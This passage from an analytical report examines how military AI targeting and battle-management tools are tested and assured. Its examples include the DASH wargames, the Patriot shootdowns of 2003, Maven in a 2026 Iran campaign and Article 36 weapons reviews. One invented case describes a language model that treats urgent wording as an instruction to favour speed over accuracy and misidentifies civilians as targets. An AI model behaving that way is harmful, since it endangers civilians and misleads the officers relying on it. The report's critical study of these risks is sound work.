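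The speed advantage is large, but its size depends on what is counted. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from the DASH 2 figures that AI produced options 400 times faster. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the DASH series, put the figure for the same experiment at 16 times. Practice may also account for some of the advantage. ExecutiveGov describes a DASH experiment in which battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the prototypes. People tend to do better the second time, so half of the crews should have started with the prototypes.

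Officials gave different impressions of the quality of the DASH 2 plans. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on Ohlund's team, told reporters that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". According to The War Zone, he gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

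Both accounts can be true. Even if people and software make errors at the same rate, the software will produce far more bad plans because it produces far more plans. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 100 a minute. One company's rate of workable options was roughly 70 percent before a possible fix. At that rate, about 1,800 of each tool's options would be unworkable. No battle manager could check them all, so the most useful figure would be the share of top-ranked options that were workable. The kind of error Claude described is also hard to spot, because the plan looks sensible unless the reviewer considers the weather.

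DASH 3 seems to show that the problem had gone away within two months, but it was a poor test of whether a tool would again choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff added its effects by hand, as airfield closures or delays. The evidence of improvement comes from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, which reports the 97 and 48 percent figures and adds that the organisers saw no "hallucinations", or invented outputs.

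The comparison also favoured the machines in several ways, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar, unclassified data, which people under pressure tended to forget. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could read them. Its 97 percent is also the best result among the competing tools, compared with a typical result for the humans.

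The Air Force judged the plans, but neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who the judges were, how many plans they scored, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Judging plans is difficult even for a neutral panel. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, points out that an operator can in principle check whether a vehicle is a truck, but a plan that fails may have been the best available, and a plan that succeeds may have rested on bad reasoning. He concludes that armed forces should assess how well people and machines together understand a situation and adapt to it over repeated decisions.

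DASH 3's headline figures compare people's plans with a machine's, so they do not measure the quality of the plans a commander would receive, which people would have chosen and corrected with the machine's help. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The figures do not include how often operators like her turned such outputs into workable plans, or how often they passed on the AI's mistakes. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

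Later experiments have been more realistic but have not filled this gap. In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for identifying objects, matching weapons to them and drafting plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one captain said his team completed five or six tasks in the time it had previously needed for one. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another experiment, in which the rules of engagement changed while crews worked. Scientists there concluded that good teamwork with AI can free up an operator's attention, but Henley does not report workload measurements or the share of plans that were workable.

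### The laboratory effect

Even an experiment that measured the whole team could mislead, because people may behave differently when they know they are being studied. Tate cites this "laboratory effect" to explain why AI tools for reading mammograms helped doctors in experiments but not in clinics. A doctor might examine every mark the software makes while under observation, but skim when there is a full list of patients and nobody is watching. Doctors could also be less careful in an experiment than in a clinic, since some people take less care when no real patient depends on the answer.

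Results can also fail to carry over to clinics because the work itself differs. Experimenters often include a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see, because otherwise they would need thousands of images to include enough of them. Doctors who expect a cancer in every second image will search harder than doctors who expect one in 200. Tate's explanation may well be right, but we cannot tell from the failure in clinics alone whether the observers or the experiments' unusual mix of cases caused it.

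A military experiment needs four things to limit these problems:

- **Real workload.** Analysts should work full shifts, with radio calls, reports to write and long periods in which nothing happens. The battle managers in DASH 2 worked in 45-minute simulations, which are long enough to overload people but not to bore them.
- **Time pressure.** The deadline should come from the operation. If the headquarters needs a sighting within 30 seconds, the analyst should have 30 seconds.
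- **Realistic error rates.** People who work with a tool that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The aircraft survey gave wrong advice about half the time and took the cadets about 12 minutes, so nobody had time to become complacent.
- **Trained users.** Participants should have the same training as the unit that will use the tool. Airmen at DASH 2 sat beside the developers and helped to improve the software, so they probably understood it better than later users would, and may have been readier to like it.

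Testing analysts with a tool that errs at a realistic rate takes a long time. If one flag in 100 is wrong, analysts must review 5,000 flags to see 50 wrong ones, which takes 50 hours at 100 flags an hour. If they accept five of the 50, the measured acceptance rate for wrong flags is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 22 percent. Testers will be tempted to save time by making the tool wrong more often, but that would put the analysts on their guard.

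A brigade could avoid this problem by hiding a few test clips in the ordinary video during exercises, with the analysts' general consent but without telling them when. The analysts would then have their normal workload and would not know which decisions were being tested. Someone must intercept any report based on these clips so that it never triggers a real strike.

### Dstl's work on human factors

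Human-factors specialists study how equipment, procedures and training affect what people can do. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Dstl set out how to apply this work to military AI, building on four years of research by a NATO group. They want to avoid "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy policy, and that person takes the blame for results they had no real power to change.

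They describe human control along six dimensions, each a matter of degree. An assessor could turn these into measurements. The tests below are hypothetical.

| Dimension | A test with the truck tool |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Is it as easy to dismiss a box, or report an unboxed truck, as to accept a box? |
| Ability to change what the system does | How long does an analyst take to switch off the boxes? |
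| Time to decide | How long does a proper check take, and how quickly do boxes arrive? |
| Understanding of the situation | With the screen blanked, can the analyst say where the vehicles were? |
| Understanding of the system | Does the analyst notice that the tool has stopped working? |
| Ability to predict the system | Shown new footage, can the analyst say where the tool will fail? |

Comparing the time a check needs with the time available could show that an analyst's control is only nominal. If a proper check takes eight seconds and a box appears every five, the analyst can check at most 62.5 percent of the boxes, however conscientious they are. Better training might shorten the check a little, but the brigade would probably need more analysts or fewer boxes.

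Boardman and McNeish want this work to start when officials write the requirements and to continue through interface design, testing, training and use. They also call for a new assessment when a unit connects the system to other systems. For example, the truck tool's analysts might cope well until the brigade adds a second screen for the convoy agent.

Supervising a system in real time is sometimes impossible, for example when an enemy jams communications or a defensive weapon must react faster than a person can. People must then control the system beforehand by setting limits on where, when and how it operates. Experiments on such a system should study the officers who set the limits and test whether they can foresee what the system will do within those limits.

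### What experiments with operators can support

The truck tool's case has a sub-claim about how well analysts correct the tool's mistakes. A good experiment could support part of it, for example that after two days' training, this brigade's analysts, working four-hour shifts at 100 flags an hour, accept no more than a fifth of version 3's wrong flags. The claim would need new evidence if the brigade doubled the workload or the supplier made the tool more accurate, because analysts might then check less. Pfaff cites an argument that, for this reason, AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

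The surveys cannot support that claim, since they involved different people and a different task, but they give the brigade good reason to test for both kinds of mistake. DASH supports the claim that AI tools can draft options much faster than battle managers in a simulation, but not yet the claim that commanders who use the tools make better decisions.

Developers often add explanations to help operators rely on a system appropriately. In DASH 2 the tools often gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this made battle managers more confident. Confidence is the wrong measure, because a persuasive reason can accompany a bad plan. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the best designs make people think critically about the output and verify it independently, while simplistic or confusing explanations can encourage misplaced trust.

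Suppose the brigade shows analysts 900 right flags and 100 wrong ones. Without explanations, they accept 85 percent of the right flags and 20 percent of the wrong ones, so they make 845 correct decisions. With explanations, those rates rise to 95 and 40 percent, and the number of correct decisions rises to 915. The commander might welcome the improvement, but the analysts now accept 40 wrong flags instead of 20, which the legal adviser may find unacceptable.

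The evidence for training is promising but indirect. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than other young people, but they were not randomly assigned to military training. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people more willing to follow its advice. An hour's introduction to the truck tool might therefore make analysts trust it more without helping them spot its errors. To find out, the brigade could train a randomly chosen half of its analysts first and give both halves the same mixture of right and wrong flags.

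## Evidence from combat use and accidents

Testers usually cannot count how many enemy trucks the analysts missed in a battle the way they can after an exercise, because there is no opposing force to tell them where its trucks were. Combat still provides the most direct evidence about the claim, because the enemy, the workload and the consequences are real, and no reviewer has to argue that a trial resembled them.

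It is hard to find out what happened when an AI tool was used in combat. If an analyst using the tool reports a bus as a military truck and the bus is attacked, someone may later film the wreckage, but a truck that the tool missed does not appear in the reports. No identical brigade fights the same battle without the tool to provide a comparison. Armed forces also keep many of their records secret. The enemy adapts once it realises what the tool can find, so last month's results may no longer apply.

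Accidents are often better documented, because investigators try to reconstruct them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot finds targets by radar, classifies them and fires interceptor missiles. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers wrote the rules it follows, so it is automated but not machine-learned. Its task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

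Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened its assigned areas, destroying eight and probably the ninth.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry into an accident on 23 March. As an RAF Tornado descended towards an air base in Kuwait, a Patriot crew's radar displayed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The computer classified tracks partly by flight profile, and its criteria were so broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, that a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

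The computer also took into account that the aircraft did not identify itself. Military aircraft carry a transponder, called identification friend or foe (IFF), that replies automatically to a radio query. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit may not have displayed. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode of IFF, but the battery did not have the codes for it.

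The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor view of the wider airspace. They had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. They fired, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

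US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The RAF's list is more useful for an assurance case because fixing the transponder would leave the other seven factors in place.

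After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how their solution failed. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18.

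Central Command's account differs. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Their agreement made them "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two launches. Central Command took more than 20 months to release this summary and did not explain the original mistake. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but it also gives no details.

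*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's part in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close to each other could create "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. If such interference caused the false track, the agreement between the batteries was very weak evidence that the track was real, because their radars would have created it together.

### Which assumptions failed

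The public summaries of these inquiries mention no formal assurance case, but people had relied on at least five assumptions. The changes below come from the inquiries, Hawley and the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

| Assumption | What happened in 2003 | Change made or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft will answer an IFF query | Encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in exercises | RAF commander recommended a check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure |
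| The criteria separate missiles from aircraft | A descending Tornado met them | Army improved the classification software |
| A battery can see the wider air picture | The Tornado's attackers depended on a radio relay | Army added satellite radio at battalion level |
| Operators will catch the computer's mistakes | Crews had learned to trust it | Training now covers such incidents and how to question the system, but is not much longer |
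| Patriot will face heavy missile attacks | Nine missiles came, among 41,000 friendly flights | Defense Science Board recommended more operator control |

The last assumption matters because the share of alarms that are false depends on the base rate of missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that Patriot recognises every enemy missile and misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. In an attack by 100 missiles during 100 friendly flights, nearly all of its alarms would be for real missiles. With nine missiles and 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones.

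The failure rate also depends on the denominator. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but two in 11 Patriot engagements is 18 percent. *Machine Failing* puts the share at 25 percent by adding a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery. The rate per flight is more useful to someone planning air routes, and the rate per engagement to a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm.

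There had been warnings. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automation in air defence. He recalls that a member of the Army's investigation later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". This is his own account, but the Defense Science Board also found that the IFF problem was well known, and the Board remained "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

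*Machine Failing* blames a procurement process in which user feedback arrived too late to change the design. It also argues that accident inquiries tend to overlook design because the military operators who staff them do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The official report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed the ship's combat system. An assurance case that relies on accident reports may therefore overstate the operators' role in accidents.

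The standby order shows why a fix needs its own evidence. Commanders meant it to add a human check, but because of it, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The batteries shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they also launched nothing and faced no more missiles, so this is weak evidence that the new rule worked. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot software when events departed from the script.

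Machine-learned systems can also meet a mix of targets nobody planned for, lose a source of information or have operators who trust them too much. With Patriot, however, investigators could examine the system's criteria, see why a Tornado met them and recommend tighter ones. A neural network has no such written criteria, so investigators would have to rerun it on altered inputs to find the cause.

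The lessons can also help buyers of other systems. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, applies them to an air defence system that the army had not yet fielded.

### Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign

Kane and Chaudhry report that the Maven Smart System, using the language model Claude, helped Central Command generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that a user can order a strike through the system and then watch its effects.

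These figures measure only pace, and would be the same whether 13 strikes or 650 had hit the wrong target. Some people still treat them as proof that the system works. A speaker in CFR's panel discussion *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* said they demonstrated "the utility of these systems".

The pace raises the question of how carefully people checked each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a proper check takes one analyst 30 minutes, 1,000 checks take 500 hours, which is one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. Staff may have checked many of the targets before the war. RTÉ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said people would always make the final decisions and that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds. An assessor would need to know how many people reviewed targets, and how long they spent on each, to judge how much protection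 those human decisions gave.

AI's share of the work is also unclear. The CFR speaker counted all 13,000 strikes as AI-assisted, but Kane and Chaudhry give that number as the campaign's total. A military official said another language model, Grok, had helped deliver 2,000 strikes in 96 hours, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*.

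Like the strike count, figures on use don't show how often a system is wrong. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Defense Department users used 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, each day. By September all US combatant commands used Maven, and it was spreading to logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). This suggests that staff find Maven useful, but they could find it just as useful if one target in 50 were wrong.

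The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military one, while The New York Times and other media reported the destruction of civilian facilities. To find out how often the targeting was correct, an assessor would need:

- every target the system proposed, including those that people rejected, with their reasons;
- the source and age of the intelligence on each target, and the version of the software;
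- the time that people spent reviewing each target;
- what each strike hit, as established by someone outside the unit that ordered it;
- the civilian harm from each strike, compared with the estimate beforehand;
- valid targets that the system overlooked;
- the judgements of analysts who assessed some of the same targets without AI.

The assessor could investigate a random sample of the 13,000 strikes instead of all of them. By the trial-count formula, if 299 randomly chosen strikes all hit the right target, that would support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 percent of the strikes went wrong. The sample has to be random because strikes that draw complaints will probably include more errors than average, and errors in places that journalists cannot reach may never come to light.

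Comparisons of operations with and without AI are rare. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The increase does not by itself show that Maven caused the harm, because the number of strikes, the rules for them or the enemy's behaviour could have changed at the same time. A stronger test would give two teams the same intelligence on the same possible targets, let only one of them use AI, and have outsiders score both.

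### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline overstates them, since the officials listed AI as one factor among several and the Pentagon has not published its conclusions. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

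AI's role in the strike remains unresolved. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he was not reporting the result of an inquiry. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility as of September, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).

Several explanations would fit what Bloomberg reported, and each calls for a different remedy. An old database might have listed the site as military. Analysts without AI could then have made the same mistake, and the remedy would be newer data. Maven might instead have had newer information and recommended the site anyway, which would be a software fault. Or staff might have had enough information to recognise the school but accepted the recommendation because of automation bias or lack of time. A log of what Maven received, what it displayed and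 what people did next would help investigators distinguish between these explanations.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. An extra AI check could help if it uses fresh data from a separate source, but if it uses the same outdated records, its agreement will be no stronger evidence than the agreement between the two Patriot batteries.

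### Collecting evidence during use

A unit can learn a lot from near misses, which are errors stopped before they do harm. If the truck tool's analysts catch 95 of every 100 wrong flags, there will be 19 near misses for every wrong flag that gets past them. A sudden rise in wrong flags would therefore appear first in the near misses, if analysts record them. Near misses can also have the same causes as accidents. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes both the 2024 shootdown and a near miss to a mix of problems, some of them systemic.

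For the truck tool, events in service might affect the case like this:

| Event | What it puts in doubt | What the brigade does |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts reject three flagged ambulances in a week | The claimed error rate for ambulances | Warns all analysts, then tests the tool on more ambulance footage |
| Drones start to fly higher than they did in tests | Whether the test footage resembles current use | Switches off the boxes at that height until testers have checked it |
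| A second search of randomly chosen video finds many missed trucks | The detection rate, perhaps because the enemy has new nets | Tells the commander the new rate and returns to a full manual search |
| A wrong flag leads to a strike on a civilian vehicle | The claim that staff catch dangerous errors | Suspends use for targeting, keeps a copy of the model and data, and investigates |

Of these, only the second search would reveal missed trucks.

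A plausible suspicion is enough reason to stop using the tool for artillery right away, if the unit can manage without it. Re-approval should take longer. Before resuming use, the brigade should have evidence about the cause, a test showing that the fix works, and a check that the fix has not created a new danger the way the Patriot standby order did.

### Iterative Assessment

*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) proposes a way to organise this learning. The paper, published by the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, uses two invented cases. In one, drones kill civilians because a pattern on traditional clothing, seen from a particular angle, triggers an error that testing had missed. In the other, a language model helps officers choose targets. It treats urgent wording in their questions as an instruction to put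 speed before accuracy, and misidentifies civilians as targets.

The two systems and their surroundings had not changed since approval, so rules that require a new review after a modification would not apply. Only people's knowledge of the systems had changed, and Kwik wants that to be enough to reopen an approval. This adds another trigger to the expiry conditions that Richard and colleagues propose for agents.

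The process has five steps:

1. **Approve provisionally.** Reviewers judge the system on the information they have and accept that later evidence may overturn their decision. All the usual tests and weapons reviews still apply.
2. **Look at the results.** After an attack, the unit uses drones and other sources to find out what happened to civilians as well as whether it hit the target. The AI system can help by logging its inputs and outputs.
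3. **Share reports.** Units tell each other and their superiors about errors, so that someone can spot a pattern.
4. **Respond before the cause is certain.** Commanders take precautions against the broadest plausible explanation until they know more.
5. **Revise the approval.** Reviewers use the reports to confirm the approval, restrict it or withdraw it.

Sharing error reports can reveal a problem that each platoon might miss on its own. Suppose the assurance case claims one error in 1,000 uses, and ten platoons each use the drones 100 times and see one error. If the claim were true, a platoon would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one error, so each commander could reasonably blame bad luck. Together, the platoons have seen ten errors in 1,000 uses. If the claim were true and the errors were independent, the chance of at least that many would be less than one in a million.

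Kwik describes how different commanders might respond to reports of drone errors involving local civilians. One stops using the drones, another uses them only where surveillance finds no local civilians, and a third uses them only in such places and only for defence. All three responses are reasonable. A fourth commander allows attacks whenever nobody nearby is wearing distinctive clothing, which is unreasonable because the reports don't identify the cause of the errors and the commander is guessing that it is clothing.

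Kwik would suspend the AI targeting adviser at once. Even if engineers traced the fault to urgent wording, telling officers to avoid certain words might not be enough, because a model that detects urgency might also respond to anger or desperation in untested ways. Kwik therefore thinks it most prudent to retire the system and recommend extensive testing, although a commander might weigh how badly an operation needs the system.

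All this takes people, surveillance aircraft and communications that commanders may want for the next attack. Kwik presents it as good practice, not a legal duty. He cites research by Hathaway and Khan that found that US post-attack assessments were slow, short of resources and often based on incomplete data. Most assessments cover whether the attack achieved its military aim, and few account for harm to civilians. An armed force that adopted the five steps without improving its assessments would have little evidence to learn from.

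A more basic objection is that Iterative Assessment accepts the first accident. Civilians are harmed before the fault is discovered, and those killed gain nothing from a safer second version. Kwik replies that no test can cover every combination of conditions in war, so some first accidents will happen however careful people are, and the aim is to prevent a second. Armed forces must still meet all existing legal requirements before they use a system, and they can decide not to use it. Once reports have revealed a danger, he argues, it would be unreasonable to keep using the system as before.

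The reply is persuasive for faults that careful people could not have found. It would not excuse the Tornado shootdown, because exercises had already exposed the weakness in IFF. Kwik himself notes that critics accuse armed forces of calling events "accidents" when the real cause is a systemic flaw, such as outdated intelligence. Bloomberg's findings suggest that Minab may be such a case.

The reply also depends on how much harm a system can do before anyone notices a fault. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 strikes a day, a fault that misdirected one strike in 100 would cause about 100 wrong strikes if it took a month to notice, but only about seven if it took two days. An armed force that expects to learn from its first mistakes should therefore start slowly, and speed up only after it has checked what the early strikes hit.

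## Legal, ethical and public grounds for accepting a system

When an armed force checks what its early strikes hit, it needs to know which results count as wrong and how many wrong results are too many. Both standards have to come from law, ethical policy, the needs of the operation and what the public will accept, because strike records can't supply them. These external considerations also determine what testers must show.

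Test results in turn affect what lawyers and commanders allow. If the truck tool can't tell army ambulances from army trucks after dusk, the legal adviser may permit its use for artillery only in daylight. The commander might then ask for a thermal camera, which would require new tests and another decision by the adviser. No amount of testing can settle some questions, such as who should answer for a death the tool helped to cause.

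### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war that binds more than 170 states. Under Article 36, any of these states that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buyers as well as makers have this duty, so a state that imports a targeting system can't simply rely on the seller's review. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

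The treaty leaves each state to decide who carries out the review and how, and states need not publish the results. Outsiders can therefore rarely judge how thorough a review was. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, published a guide for reviewers in 2006. Reviewers following it would ask roughly these questions:

- Does a treaty ban the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers?
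- Would it cause injury or suffering beyond what its military purpose requires?
- Can its users direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects?
- Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment?
- Would it offend "the dictates of public conscience"? The phrase comes from the Martens clause, an old provision that the protocol repeats. Lawyers disagree about whether that clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself.

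For most AI systems, the hardest question is whether the weapon can be directed at a specific target. Testers can measure how far a shell lands from its aiming point, but when a weapon finds its own target, what it hits depends partly on its training data. Reviewers judge a weapon in its normal or expected use, not in every conceivable misuse, so they need the same precise account of the operating context that an assurance case requires.

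The truck tool fires nothing, and a lawyer could reasonably call it an intelligence aid that needs no weapons review. Another could reply that once a headquarters passes flags to artillery, the tool is part of how that headquarters attacks. The cautious course would be to review the whole chain from camera to gun. The reviewer would then need technical evidence like this:

| What the reviewer must establish | Evidence about the truck tool |
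|---|---|
| What exactly is under review | The software version, the cameras and the orders for using them |
| Whether staff can direct attacks at military targets | Error rates for each type of vehicle, after the analysts' check |
| Whether performance holds in the expected conditions | Results by terrain, light and camera angle, and what happens outside the tested range |
| Whether people can stop a mistake | The time staff take to reject a flag or cancel a fire mission |
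| Whether an enemy could turn the tool against civilians | Results of deliberate attempts to make it flag buses |

Few lawyers can tell whether testers counted one ambulance as 50 separate test cases, so an engineer has to work through the evidence with them. The UK Ministry of Defence requires AI teams to take legal advice at the start of a project and at relevant stages afterwards. A lawyer who joins early can ask for footage of ambulances while there is still time to collect it.

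A one-time review suits an artillery shell, which stays the same after approval, much better than a regularly updated model. If a review takes three months and the supplier releases a version every month, version 6 will be available by the time the lawyers approve version 3. The unit must then use an old version or an unreviewed one. A system that learns in use may have no fixed version to review.

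Lawyers generally expect a new review when a modification changes what a weapon does. But retraining can change the mistakes a model makes without changing its described function. One response is to freeze the model, and another is to approve a limited range of changes in advance, provided that each new version passes legal tests with a separate error limit for each protected kind of vehicle. An update that found more trucks but doubled the errors on ambulances would then go back to the lawyers. Kwik's Iterative Assessment would also reopen the approval of an unchanged system when a unit discovered a fault.

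### From the duty of distinction to a measurable claim

The law requires armed forces to distinguish military objectives from civilian objects and to attack only military objectives. Under the protocol, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The truck tool relies on appearance, which often indicates a vehicle's nature but rarely its use.

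| Vehicle | Tool's likely response | Usual legal position | What else staff need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army supply truck | Flags it | Military objective | Whether attacking it now offers an advantage |
| Army ambulance built on the same chassis | Flags it | Protected | Whether it carries a medical emblem or belongs to a medical unit |
| Civilian lorry full of shells | Ignores it | Military objective because of its use | What it is carrying |
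| Former army truck that an aid agency now owns | Flags it | Civilian object | Who is using it |

Even a perfect recogniser of army trucks would therefore not ensure that every attack was lawful. The adviser can still turn part of the duty into a claim that testers can check:

1. **Limit the claim to the tool's part.** The tool helps staff to find vehicles that look military. Staff must establish a vehicle's use from other sources.
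2. **Separate the groups that need protection.** Ambulances, buses, lorries and aid vehicles each get their own error rate.
3. **Measure the errors that could kill someone.** Testers count the protected vehicles that reach the artillery as confirmed military trucks, not every wrong box on the analyst's screen.
4. **State the conditions and the limit.** "In daylight, on the roads in sector A, version 3 and its analysts together pass on fewer than one ambulance in 200 as a military truck."

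To support the last claim with 95 percent confidence, testers would need to run 598 independent trials with ambulances without an error. The law doesn't set the figure of one in 200, so somebody has to choose it and defend it. If drones filmed 400 ambulance journeys a month in the sector, that rate would produce an average of two errors a month. The adviser might find that intolerable, even though the rate sounds low.

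One way to choose a limit is to compare the tool with current practice. The ministry's directive suggests that a replacement could meet targets that are "Globally At Least Equivalent" to existing ones, where those are acceptable. For the truck tool, an overall comparison could hide a greater risk to one group. Suppose analysts working alone wrongly pass on ten buses and one ambulance a month, and analysts with the tool pass on four buses and five ambulances. The total falls from 11 to nine, but five times as many ambulances are put in danger. The adviser should therefore ask for equivalence within each protected group.

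The brigade may have footage of only 60 ambulances. Sixty trials without an error would rule out only error rates of about 5 percent or more. Rather than wait for more footage, the adviser could forbid using the tool's flags for artillery near hospitals and on evacuation routes, and require confirmation from a separate source everywhere else. The law determines what the testers must show, and if they have too little evidence, the brigade can use the tool in fewer places.

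The protocol also requires an attacker, when in doubt, to presume that something normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The tool's designers could help by giving analysts an "uncertain" label that stops a sighting from going any further. A high confidence score would not remove legal doubt, because the score reflects what the vehicle looks like and the doubt may be about who is using it.

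### What remains for the commander to judge

Even when a target is correctly identified, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If an army truck is parked beside a market, software can estimate how many people are within the blast radius, and testers can check its estimates against crowds of known size. But the advantage of destroying the truck depends on the commander's plan and on whether the truck is carrying bread or a bridge that enemy tanks need that night.

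Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, so a program that labelled strikes "proportionate" would have to apply somebody's judgement about how many civilian deaths a given military advantage justifies. Testers could check whether the program applied that judgement consistently, but they could not show that the judgement was right.

The commander must also take all feasible precautions, such as checking the target again, using a smaller weapon or waiting. When Britain ratified the protocol, it said it understood "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Tests can inform this judgement. For example, they might show that a second drone pass takes six minutes and reduces wrong identifications from four in 100 to one in 100. The commander can easily wait six minutes if the trucks are parked for the night,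 but that may be too long if they are rocket launchers about to fire on a town.

If a strike hits a bus, several people may have contributed. The supplier might have mislabelled some training images, an officer might have lowered the tool's threshold, and an analyst might have had five seconds to check the flag. Logs and tests can establish what each of them did and could have prevented, but dividing the blame is a moral and legal question. Under the ministry's directive, people stay responsible for what AI does in defence, this responsibility does not fall on the operator alone, and officials must name who answers for each contribution, such as the correctness of the training data.

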